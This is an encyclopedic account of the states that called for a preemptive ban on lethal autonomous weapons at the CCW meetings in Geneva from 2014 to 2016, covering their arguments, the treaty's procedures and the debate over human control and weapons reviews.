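# States calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW meetings, 2014–2016

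## The weapons treaty and Pakistan's first call for a ban, 2013

Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, would select and attack targets without further human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms, held three informal meetings in Geneva to discuss them. Some states wanted a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibiting the weapons before anyone has built or used them. Pakistan was the first to call for one, in May 2013 at a different UN body. The number of states calling for a ban grew from five in May 2014 to 14 in April 2016 and 19 after the CCW's Review Conference in December 2016. The informal meetings had no power to negotiate such a treaty.

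### The weapons

States never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one most used in 2013 appears in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which defines "lethal autonomous robotics" as robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, was then the Special Rapporteur, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council. He noted that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both used this definition but drew very different conclusions from it. Diplomats at the CCW later preferred the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners preferred "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots".

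Heyns classified weapons by the part a person plays. With an armed drone, a human is "in the loop", because an operator chooses the target and fires. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can override its actions. Heyns thought this safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because the machine may act within nanoseconds, on information the supervisor cannot see. In such cases he counted the weapon as autonomous. With a fully autonomous weapon, people are "out of the loop", although they still set its goals and switch it on. He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings. An autonomous machine can operate in open and changing surroundings, so its behaviour may be unpredictable.

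According to Heyns, nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Some weapons already came close. The US Navy's Phalanx system automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy seeks out and destroys radar emitters. The guard robots that Samsung Techwin supplied for the border between the two Koreas had an "automatic mode", though people operated them at the time. The United States told the Human Rights Council that its Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, met the basic definition in the report. If so, a ban on everything within that definition would have covered weapons that states already owned, and its supporters would have had to write exceptions or choose a narrower definition.

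### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, including the rules for joining and for negotiating additions, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but only 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants. A ban on autonomous weapons adopted as a protocol could therefore have left out the states most likely to build them.

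Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, became the favourite precedent of supporters of a ban. States adopted it in 1995, and it prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. UNODA cites it as an example of banning a weapon before its first use.

Any party may propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. Adopting one is much harder because the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party could have blocked a ban even if a large majority supported it.

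States attend CCW meetings as parties, signatories or observers. Parties have ratified or acceded to the convention and are bound by it, signatories have signed but not ratified it, and observers have done neither. All three can speak, but only parties can make decisions. A signatory or observer could therefore call for a ban but could not help decide whether the CCW started work on one.

### Heyns's report and the moratorium

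In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, an early and detailed case against the weapons. On 23 April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign sought a treaty ban and had nine organisations on its steering committee. Heyns's report went online three days after the launch.

Heyns did not argue that autonomous weapons could never be lawful, and he accepted that a robot would not act out of revenge, panic or fear and could hold its fire where a frightened soldier might shoot. But he doubted whether a robot could meet two duties under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which are to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. A robot might fail to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering.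 It might also be unable to judge a target's military value, which changes as the fighting goes on. Heyns also worried that there was no adequate legal way to hold anyone accountable for what such a machine did. Finally, he asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide who dies. If it is, he wrote, no degree of technical competence could justify deploying them.

Heyns wanted governments to act early. Little may be known about the risks of a new weapon before it exists, but once it does, vested interests may block efforts to control it. *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reprinted a press statement in which Heyns asked for "a collective pause worldwide".

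Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to call on every state to adopt a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. A panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields would propose that framework and publish its report within a year.

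Such a moratorium is temporary, and each state imposes it on itself. The framework that follows it might permit some of the weapons, restrict them or prohibit them all. A preemptive ban prohibits them all by treaty from the outset. Heyns commended a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 as "a form of moratorium", although it allowed the development and fielding of autonomous weapons if officials followed certain procedures. The campaign endorsed his proposal for a moratorium, but only as a first step towards a ban.

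### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and governments debated the weapons in a multilateral forum for the first time. Each speaker had up to three minutes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) lists 20 states that discussed the weapons. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by Article 36, a British group in the campaign, gives the number as 24.

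Pakistan spoke twice, both times through its delegate Mariam Aftab. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) transcribes both statements from the UN's video recording. Aftab first spoke for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 56 states by the campaign's count. She agreed that governments should act before the technology overtook them, and asked Heyns whether national moratoria would suffice or whether states needed to begin an international process towards a ban. She did not say which the organisation preferred, so its other members cannot be counted as supporters of a ban from this statement alone.

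Speaking for Pakistan itself, Aftab saw a need "to move beyond national moratoria" and said that the international community "should consider a ban on the use of lethal autonomous robotics". She cited Protocol IV on blinding lasers as a precedent, arguing that the risks were similar in nature and warranted the same kind of restriction.

Much of the statement concerned drones. When one side bears only economic costs and exposes none of its fighters to danger, Aftab said, the result is "no longer war but one-sided killing". Aftab argued that wars would become more frequent as they became cheaper, and that developing countries, which had borne the brunt of wars since the end of the Cold War, would suffer most. Experience with drones, Aftab added, had shown that such technologies are almost impossible to restrict once they are in operation. Pakistan had particular reason to raise the issue, since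 US drone strikes had killed about 3,000 people there, according to the International Association of Democratic Lawyers, which spoke in the same debate. The United Kingdom objected to comparing drones with autonomous weapons because a human operator selects and engages a drone's targets. Pakistan's argument would still apply despite this difference, because it rests on the claim that governments seldom give up a military advantage after they have acquired it.

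Accounts differ on how strong Pakistan's demand was. According to the press summary by UN Geneva (2013), Pakistan recommended that the international community prohibit the weapons, while The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* quotes Aftab as asking states to consider "a complete ban". The newspaper may have worked from the written text, since Wareham notes that Pakistan departed from its text in at least one other place. In the recording, which is better evidence of what the Council heard, Aftab asked states to consider a ban on use. Read narrowly, that covers less than Heyns's moratorium, which extended to testing and production. But she also wanted restrictions "at the earliest possible stage in their development", so Pakistan probably did not mean to leave development unrestricted.

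No other state called for a ban that day. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium, and Algeria asked what further measures Heyns would advise. Brazil backed the proposed panel, Morocco suggested a code of conduct, and China thought it was too early in the discussion for anything but more study. France said it neither possessed nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently.

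The United Kingdom was the only state to oppose a ban openly. Its delegate considered existing international law sufficient and said that the government had "no plans to call for or to support an international ban". Article 36 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both report that the UK also rejected the moratorium. According to the transcript, the delegate did not mention a moratorium, but their reading is fair because a government that considers existing law sufficient has no reason to halt work while others draft new rules.

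### The move to the CCW

Several governments thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for the subject. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all wanted it in a forum concerned with arms control or humanitarian law, and Brazil and France named the CCW. France argued that the CCW combined the necessary legal, technical and military expertise. The United States wanted the participation of states that had built autonomous functions into their weapons or were considering it. Their participation mattered because a ban that the likely makers ignored would achieve little. But using the CCW also gave those makers a veto, because it cannot decide anything over the objection of a party, while the Human Rights Council can pass a resolution by majority vote.

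By October 2013, when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee met in New York, support for the CCW was broad. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) collects statements by 16 countries. The United States favoured an "informal, exploratory discussion", and the United Kingdom now said the subject was well within the CCW's remit. Costa Rica called on states to consider national moratoria and discuss an eventual prohibition. Pakistan asked for international regulation and an international regime to curtail production, but did not use the word "ban" in the passages the campaign reproduced.

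France was to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November, and its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, drafted a mandate for talks. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, describes the bargaining over it. India obtained a phrase tying the discussion to the convention's purposes. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing", so that the talks would cover present as well as future weapons, but this also failed. Neither Cuba nor China used its power to block the text, and the meeting adopted the mandate on 15 November 2013, less than six months after the debate in the Human Rights Council.

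The mandate, reproduced in Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), provided for a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to discuss questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would then report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility". So delegates had no authority to negotiate a protocol or even to adopt joint recommendations, and the chair's report would not commit any government. A state could call for a ban at the meeting and the chair could record the call, but any further step needed a new decision by consensus.

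The parties renewed the talks twice. The mandate for 2015, reproduced by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, again provided only for discussion and a chair's report. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) records the decision to hold a third meeting, again under the German ambassador Michael Biontino. Attendance at the first meeting set a record, according to UN Geneva (2014). Wareham puts it at 87 states in one passage and 86 in another (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted only parties to the convention at the third meeting, so attendance at the two meetings cannot be compared directly.

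| Meeting | Dates | Chair | States attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 86 or 87 |
| Second | 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | No figure available |
| Third | 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | More than three-quarters of the 123 parties |

The 2016 mandate went slightly further than the earlier ones. According to UNODA, it allowed the experts to recommend further work to the Review Conference that December, but only by consensus.

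## Five states and their reasons, May 2014

The first informal meeting opened on 13 May 2014 with a speech by Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, who urged delegates to take "bold action" before the weapons existed. Thirty states then gave general statements. Ecuador spoke first and called for a ban, as did Egypt, Pakistan and, by most accounts, the Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy. Over the next three days, 18 outside experts spoke on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Cuba called for a ban in the closing session on 16 May. Wareham and the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* both list these five states as calling for a ban.

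### What each state asked for

| State | Date | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 13 May | An international protocol prohibiting the design and use of the weapons |
| Egypt | 13 May | A prohibition as the outcome of the CCW talks, and a moratorium in the meantime |
| Holy See | 13 May | Action before the technology advances and spreads |
| Pakistan | 13 and 16 May | A preemptive ban through a dedicated CCW protocol, and an immediate moratorium by all states on development and use |
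| Cuba | 16 May | A legally binding framework prohibiting the weapons before anyone uses them |

The Holy See is the doubtful case. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) prints the full statement by the Holy See's representative, Silvano Tomasi, which does not explicitly ask for a ban. But Tomasi did say that humans must always take part in decisions to kill, and he cited the protocol on blinding lasers as an example of acting in time, so it is reasonable to count the Holy See among the supporters. He was more direct in April 2015, when he said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control, according to Vatican Radio (2015).

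In 2013 Pakistan had asked states to consider a ban on use. It went much further in October 2014, when its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that states must ban both "further development and use", as Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014) reports. But a week earlier Pakistan had asked for rules to ensure that states used armed drones and autonomous weapons only in accordance with international law, which implies that some uses could be lawful. Both statements appear in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014). In the same collection, Cuba asks for a binding instrument within either the United Nations or the CCW, so it did not insist on the CCW, where one party could block an agreement.

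Egypt was only a signatory of the CCW, so it had no part in the convention's decisions. Its delegate, Walid Abdelnasser, argued from experience that it is better to ban an excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapon before it is deployed than afterwards. This argument applies to autonomous weapons only if they would be excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and delegations disagreed about whether they would be.

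Austria is not among the five because it did not call for a ban. It called for a freeze on existing programmes and asked states not to start new ones. Spain thought a moratorium was premature until states had agreed on its scope, and France feared that it would hamper civilian research. Both spoke on 13 May, three days before Austria made its proposal, so they were probably objecting to the general idea of a moratorium. The dates come from the notes to *Humanitarian arms control*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute chapter by Boulanin and Grip, who nevertheless present the remarks as replies to Austria.

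### Machines and decisions about life and death

Ecuador called it unacceptable to assign fundamental decisions about life and death to such weapons. Pakistan called the weapons unethical for the same reason. Tomasi gave the fullest version of the argument. He said that a decision to kill calls for compassion and insight, which no one can program into a machine. Humans apply them imperfectly in the heat of war, but soldiers' natural aversion to killing sometimes leads them to show mercy, and letting a machine decide removes that possibility. He concluded that even software able to satisfy the law of war would not be enough, because no human would be meaningfully involved in the killing.

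The United States rejected the premise that machines decide anything. Its delegates said that a weapon matches what its sensors detect against criteria that people have set, and that those people remain responsible for when and where to deploy it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise warned delegates not to treat machines as if they were human. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group in the campaign, told the meeting that the laws of war depend on recognising the people who are about to be killed. The American argument corrects some loose language but does not answer the objection, because someone who sets general criteria in advance may never have considered the particular person the weapon kills.

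Some delegates sought a legal basis for the moral argument in the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience apply in cases that no treaty covers. Heyns, speaking in a personal capacity, thought the clause was meant for exactly this kind of situation. The United States replied that the clause prohibits no weapon, and that if it did, the law would change whenever public opinion did. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the International Court of Justice had found the clause effective in dealing with rapidly changing technology. The court's view makes the clause relevant, but justifying a ban would take a further argument.

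Austria, Germany and Sweden also found it unacceptable to leave lethal decisions to machines, according to Boulanin and Grip, but none of them called for a ban at the meeting. A government can accept the moral argument and just promise not to build such weapons itself. To show that a treaty was necessary, supporters of a ban had to say what other states would do without one.

### Compliance with the law and accountability

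All five states doubted that the weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, though with different degrees of confidence. Cuba expressed "serious concerns" and Ecuador had many questions. Pakistan said that nobody could program the weapons to comply, because they would lack morality and intuition. Tomasi also thought compliance impossible. He said that telling a combatant from a civilian, or weighing military gain against human suffering, is already very hard for people, and that programming cannot reduce these judgments to a technical matter.

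Experts and states disagreed about what machines might eventually do. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for the weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that no formula could balance military advantage against civilian deaths. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, assumed that computers would one day be able to make the distinction. Israel called it "unfounded" to argue that they never could. The United Kingdom suggested that a weapon unable to comply with the law everywhere might still be lawful where no civilians were present, with a high level of human oversight.

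These uncertainties support a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because better technology might remove them. Sweden thought existing law effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being, but that technical progress might change this. Pakistan also made an argument that did not depend on technical forecasts. After a panel of legal experts agreed that the weapons were not inherently illegal, Pakistan's delegate said such a weapon was "a killing machine" rather than an ordinary weapon in human hands, so it was "highly debatable" whether the same legal principles could simply carry over.

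The five also worried that no one would answer for unlawful killings. Ecuador asked who would be responsible for war crimes, and both the Holy See and Pakistan warned of an "accountability vacuum". A court cannot usefully punish a machine, the programmer may not have intended the killing, and the commander may not have been able to foresee it. Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, answered that responsibility attaches to launching the attack, so the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape the law. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control replied that this treats the launch as the final human decision, even though the weapon would choose targets afterwards.

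Sweden considered states legally responsible for the use of any weapon, autonomous or not. This partly answers the objection, since an injured state would still know whom to hold liable. But a court might still be unable to convict any individual, because that depends on what the people involved knew and intended.

### Easier wars and an arms race

The Holy See and Pakistan also argued that autonomous weapons would make war more likely. Tomasi accepted that armies may legitimately protect their own soldiers. But he argued that when a country expects no casualties and hears no tales of horror from its own side, its government faces less political risk in fighting, and fear of that risk deters hasty wars. Pakistan said the weapons would lower the threshold for going to war and bring back the "one-sided killing" it had condemned in 2013. Cuba added in October that only developed states could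 afford the technology, which would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, replied that other means of warfare also lower the attacker's risk, and that international law already obliges states to settle disputes peacefully. His first point is serious, because the argument about risk applies equally to armed drones with human operators, and none of the five states proposed to ban those at the meeting. His second point is weaker, because the supporters of a ban were describing how governments behave when war is less risky for them, and that legal duty does not remove the temptation to use force. Austria, Germany and Japan shared the concern about the use of force but did not ask for a ban.

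Tomasi expected developers to argue that if they did not build the weapons, someone else would. He responded that smaller states and armed groups could probably not invent complex autonomous weapons but could copy them fairly easily once larger states had developed them. New weapons from crossbows to drones, he said, had given their inventors only a temporary advantage. Pakistan warned of an "unchecked" robotic arms race and added in October that the states developing the weapons would in time become vulnerable to them.

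The risk of an arms race, unlike the moral argument, is a direct reason for a treaty. If each state builds the weapons because it fears that its rivals will, none has much reason to stop alone. A treaty would remove that fear only if states trusted one another to comply, which would be difficult if permitted and prohibited weapons differed only in their software.

Weapons that could better distinguish combatants from civilians would weaken the claim that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law, but they would not affect Tomasi's moral objection. They could also strengthen the security argument, because a more effective weapon gives its owner a larger advantage and its rivals more reason to acquire one.

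### Pakistan's strategic interests

Pakistan spoke more about strategic stability than the other four states. Both Pakistan and India, its larger neighbour and rival, have nuclear weapons. In the session on ethics, Pakistan asked whether possessing autonomous weapons would justify keeping nuclear capabilities. In the military session, it called autonomous weapons "highly destabilizing" and said that countermeasures could include nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Pakistan seems to have been concerned that a country unable to match its opponent's autonomous weapons would rely more on its nuclear arsenal.

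In its statements that October, Pakistan raised autonomous weapons as part of a wider complaint about military inequality. Dawn reports that Akram listed them with missile defences, non-nuclear strategic weapons and armed drones, and objected to "absolute security" for some states at the expense of others. According to Aaj News, he also linked autonomous weapons to the drone strikes that Pakistan condemned as violations of sovereignty.

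Pakistan's later statements refer more explicitly to the region. In one from 2025, it said that one nuclear-armed state had already used autonomous loitering munitions (armed drones that circle while searching for a target) against another, apparently referring to its fighting with India that year. In another, it renewed its offer to India of a "Strategic Restraint Regime" to avoid an arms race. These statements came more than a decade after Pakistan first called for a ban, so they are weak evidence of its motives in 2013 and 2014, although it would be natural for Pakistan to want a ban on weapons that a richer rival might acquire first.

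Strategic weakness alone does not explain the demand for a ban either. India too told the May meeting that any controls should not widen the technology gap between states, or encourage the use of force because one side would suffer fewer casualties. It mentioned a ban or moratorium as something to consider but did not call for either.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

Ecuador called Protocol IV "an excellent example", Tomasi cited it, and other speakers referred to it repeatedly. Its ban on use and transfer is narrower than these references suggest. Article 1 covers only lasers specifically designed, as at least one of their combat functions, to blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires parties to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to the legitimate military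 use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

The protocol does not forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile blinding lasers. Ecuador wanted to prohibit the design of autonomous weapons, and Pakistan soon asked for a ban on their development, so both went beyond their own precedent.

The Czech Republic told the closing session that autonomous weapons were "nothing like blinding lasers". Its delegate asked whether states knew enough about the future weapons to say what they wanted to regulate, limit or ban. The Czechs had already pointed out that a ban on research would be difficult because military and civilian robotics are closely related. But they said they could accept a ban on search-and-destroy operations without a human in the loop, as long as it did not cover air defence.

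The Czech objection is sound on definition. Protocol IV identifies a weapon by the injury its makers intend. An autonomous weapon may injure people with ordinary bullets or explosives, and differs from other weapons in how it selects its targets. Designers could add that capability to many aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles, so a ban would require armed forces to give up much more than a single kind of laser. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) similarly treats the weapons as a category of capabilities, not as one or two types.

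The precedent still shows that the CCW can reach consensus on a preemptive ban. It also suggests that civilian applications need not prevent a ban, since Protocol IV prohibited only lasers of a specified design and purpose. It gives less reason to expect consensus on a capability that several armed forces hoped to benefit from.

### Pakistan and "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control attracted the most support of any idea at the meeting. It requires a human to exercise real control over the choice of targets and each attack. The campaign group Article 36 had promoted the idea, and Austria, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and others endorsed it or stressed its importance. The campaign saw it as a route to a ban. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) describes it as a possible basis for prohibiting weapons that humans cannot control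 in this way.

On the last day, Pakistan's delegate called the notion "vague" and said it would not satisfy Pakistan as an alternative to prohibiting fully autonomous weapons that kill people. Pakistan wanted "clear and common rules with no uncertainty". It also considered national legal reviews of new weapons insufficient, because each state conducts its own.

This distrust was well founded. Germany and Switzerland supported human control, but both asked what the phrase meant. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical session, reported wide agreement on keeping some form of human control but no clear definition of it. The United Kingdom said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons, although it had ruled out supporting a ban a year earlier. A government could therefore endorse the principle, interpret it for itself and accept no new legal obligation.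 India also found the concept vague. The United States preferred its own phrase, "appropriate" human judgment, which it applied to the whole process of developing and using a weapon.

Pakistan's alternative does not avoid the difficulty, because states drafting a protocol against fully autonomous weapons would still have to decide how much human involvement takes a weapon outside the ban. The ICRC suggested a practical way to approach this question, by examining how people control existing weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. Pakistan's objection is stronger as a point about sequence, because states that agreed on the principle first might stop there and never negotiate the prohibition. Pakistan said it did not expect a solution at one meeting but wanted formal talks on a binding instrument and "not just endless discussions".

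### The chair's report

Simon-Michel circulated a draft report on the final afternoon. Delegates did not debate it, and he accepted only small corrections. The report mentions four ways forward: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research and a preemptive ban. It also records that most delegations thought it too early to say where the discussions would lead.

The chair did not favour any particular outcome, but in closing he reminded delegates that the CCW had dealt with weapons before they became operational, and he too cited Protocol IV. No state that spoke in the final session objected to the CCW's work on the subject, although China and Russia deferred their position on further talks until November. Switzerland suggested that states consider a more collective report next time, or allow the experts to draft recommendations.

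## From five states to fourteen, 2015 to April 2016

Between April 2015 and April 2016, nine more states called for a ban at CCW meetings, bringing the total to 14. Four did so in 2015 and five in a single week in April 2016. According to Wareham, 90 states attended the second informal meeting and 94 attended the third, by which time 67 had stated a view on the weapons in some multilateral forum. About one in five of those 67 supported a ban.

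### Ghana, Bolivia, Zimbabwe and the State of Palestine

Ghana called for a ban on 16 April 2015, in a session on human rights and ethics. Its delegate said the weapons "must be proscribed before they are fully developed". The next day Ghana described a narrower treaty, which would regulate autonomous weapons and ban the production of those that could not meet humanitarian and human rights law. Read strictly, this treaty would permit autonomous weapons that could comply.

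Bolivia first addressed the subject on the last afternoon of the same meeting, after the chair had presented his draft report. It asked for a ban because it thought no one should delegate decisions about the right to life, and it doubted that existing law could deal with the weapons.

The date of Palestine's call is uncertain. At the April meeting, Palestine asked for an international framework to prohibit the introduction of the weapons, and Wareham counted it as a supporter from then on. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) dates the call to 13 November 2015, during the CCW's annual meeting. Zimbabwe had called for a ban at the same meeting the day before, in its first statement on the weapons.

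### Five states in one week

Algeria was the first state to announce its support for a ban at the third meeting, on 11 April 2016. A year earlier it had wanted more time to consider the subject, especially from the perspective of the Global South. It now favoured a binding prohibition covering every stage from design to use. Costa Rica spoke next and urged states to prohibit the weapons before anyone built them, as they had done with blinding lasers. It later said that machines should not decide whether people live, because they are amoral and do not die.

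Mexico followed on 13 April, and Chile and Nicaragua on 14 April. Chile was concerned about the risks of weapons without human control. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), an account by two attendees, lists Nicaragua among ten states that stressed the need for a clear system of accountability.

| State | Date | Meeting | Request | Status in the CCW at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
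| Pakistan | 30 May 2013 | Human Rights Council | That states consider a ban on use | Party |
| Ecuador | 13 May 2014 | First informal meeting | A protocol prohibiting design and use | Party |
| Egypt | 13 May 2014 | First informal meeting | A prohibition, with a moratorium in the meantime | Signatory |
| Holy See | 13 May 2014 | First informal meeting | Early action, and from April 2015 a prohibition | Party |
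| Cuba | 16 May 2014 | First informal meeting | A binding prohibition before anyone uses the weapons | Party |
| Ghana | 16 April 2015 | Second informal meeting | A prohibition before full development | Not a party |
| Bolivia | 17 April 2015 | Second informal meeting | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | Party |
| Zimbabwe | 12 November 2015 | CCW annual meeting | A ban | Not a party |
| State of Palestine | 13 November 2015 | CCW annual meeting | A prohibition, already requested in April 2015 | Party |
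| Algeria | 11 April 2016 | Third informal meeting | A binding ban on acquisition, design, development, testing, deployment, transfer and use | Party |
| Costa Rica | 11 April 2016 | Third informal meeting | A prohibition before anyone builds the weapons | Party |
| Mexico | 13 April 2016 | Third informal meeting | Negotiation of a binding preemptive ban, not necessarily in the CCW | Party |
| Chile | 14 April 2016 | Third informal meeting | A preemptive ban | Party |
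| Nicaragua | 14 April 2016 | Third informal meeting | A preemptive ban | Party |

Half of the 14 states were in Latin America and the Caribbean. The states trying to slow the talks were mostly richer and more advanced in military technology, according to Acheson's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons as support for prohibition* (2016).

### Supporters outside the treaty

Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe were not parties to the CCW, so they could not help adopt a negotiating mandate or block consensus on a weak one. The other 11 could do both, but blocking a weak mandate would probably have ended talks they wanted to continue.

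The UN General Assembly decides by majority, as a former UN disarmament chief points out in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Moving the subject there would have given Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe a vote. The Holy See and Palestine, which are parties to the CCW, would not have had one, because they are only observers in the Assembly.

The difference in standing between observers and parties persisted. According to Varella's *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (2024), the chair of the later formal expert group consulted observers separately from the parties in June 2024, whereas earlier consultations had included both.

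### How the campaign counted supporters

The total of 14 comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which kept the list and wanted it to grow. States did not sign a common text, so campaigners had to judge what each delegate meant, and they accepted equivalent wording. In a footnote to Ghana's statement, Wareham explains that "proscribed" is another way of saying that states should prohibit the weapons. Chile made its position clear in 2016, when its representative told the campaign to "put us on the list".

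The campaign did not count states that only wanted to keep a ban under consideration. In 2015 Sri Lanka said that the CCW must discuss a preemptive ban, and Croatia said a prohibition should not be "unthinkable". Zambia wanted a ban "on the table" in 2016, and Sierra Leone thought Heyns's moratorium made sense. None of these four states appeared on the campaign's list. Chile was not on it in 2015 either. It had already suggested a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, but a protocol can restrict a weapon without banning it.

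China's position was less clear. In 2015 it called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons worrisome, and it pressed legal experts who opposed a ban to explain what harm one would do. In April 2016 it repeated a proposal "to preemptively ban certain evil weapons", but it did not say that these included autonomous weapons, and in the same week it declined to define autonomous weapons. China could have agreed to ban a few "evil" weapons and still developed most autonomous ones, so the campaign was right to leave it off the list.

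The list shows reasonably well which governments had publicly endorsed a prohibition, but less well what they would have accepted in a treaty, because Ghana's conditional wording counts the same as Algeria's detailed demand.

### Disagreements among the supporters

Algeria's list of prohibited acts was the widest. It included testing, design and acquisition, which all come before a weapon is used, so Algeria's ban would have stopped the technology earlier than a ban on use. It would also have been harder to verify, because governments can rarely inspect another state's design work or software.

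Mexico differed from Pakistan over where to negotiate. Pakistan had asked for a CCW protocol, though in 2016 it also asked whether discussions in the General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament, another UN forum, would help. Mexico said that negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW". Governments had negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW twice before. After the CCW agreed only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada started the talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the CCW failed to act on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started the talks that produced the 2008 treaty on those weapons. No single state could veto either agreement, but the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan joined neither treaty.

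Cuba wanted to treat semi-autonomous weapons separately from fully autonomous ones. It thought they needed regulation but "not necessarily prohibition", and that a human must stay in the loop for decisions to target and fire. This approach would let armed forces keep many existing weapons. It would also require negotiators to agree on two boundaries, one between full and partial autonomy and another between semi-autonomous weapons that need new rules and ordinary weapons.

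The supporters also had different weapons in mind. Pakistan defined autonomy as the "ability to select targets" and included force used in defence. Taken literally, that might cover air and missile defences already in service. Egypt seemed to count only machines that learn as fully autonomous, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build one.

### Existing law and weapons reviews

Opponents of a ban relied most on existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. At the third meeting, the United Kingdom said a ban was unnecessary as long as governments made sure they could use a weapon lawfully before approving it. France thought it premature to discuss a ban because humanitarian law already provided a relevant standard, and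 it would not consider developing or using weapons that could not comply with that law in complex surroundings. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey also considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

In a May 2016 letter, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), the British minister Tobias Ellwood warned that a new treaty might undermine humanitarian law by giving the impression that it was inadequate. This argument is unconvincing because states had already banned blinding lasers and other weapons by treaty without giving up the general rules.

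Pakistan had objected to such reviews since 2014, and in April 2015 it called them a "purely national exercise". Some of the sharpest criticism came from China and India, which had not endorsed a ban. China called the reviews "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and asked why states had created the CCW if Article 36 was enough. India asked how often reviewing states had rejected a weapon, and at what point gradual upgrades turn a weapon into a new one that requires review.

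The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the provision, told the 2015 meeting that few states complied with the obligation, and that they disclosed little and applied different standards. In its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), the group added that states had created the CCW partly because they realised that national reviews would not prevent every problem and that they needed a forum for banning or restricting weapons together.

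These replies show that reviews are not enough. A review tests a weapon against existing law, so it cannot settle whether the law should change, and two honest governments may reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. But the replies support a treaty requiring human control, or common standards for reviews, as much as they support a ban. As an interim step, the United States proposed a document on "best practices" for reviews, which would have helped states that lacked a procedure but left each state free to judge its own weapons.

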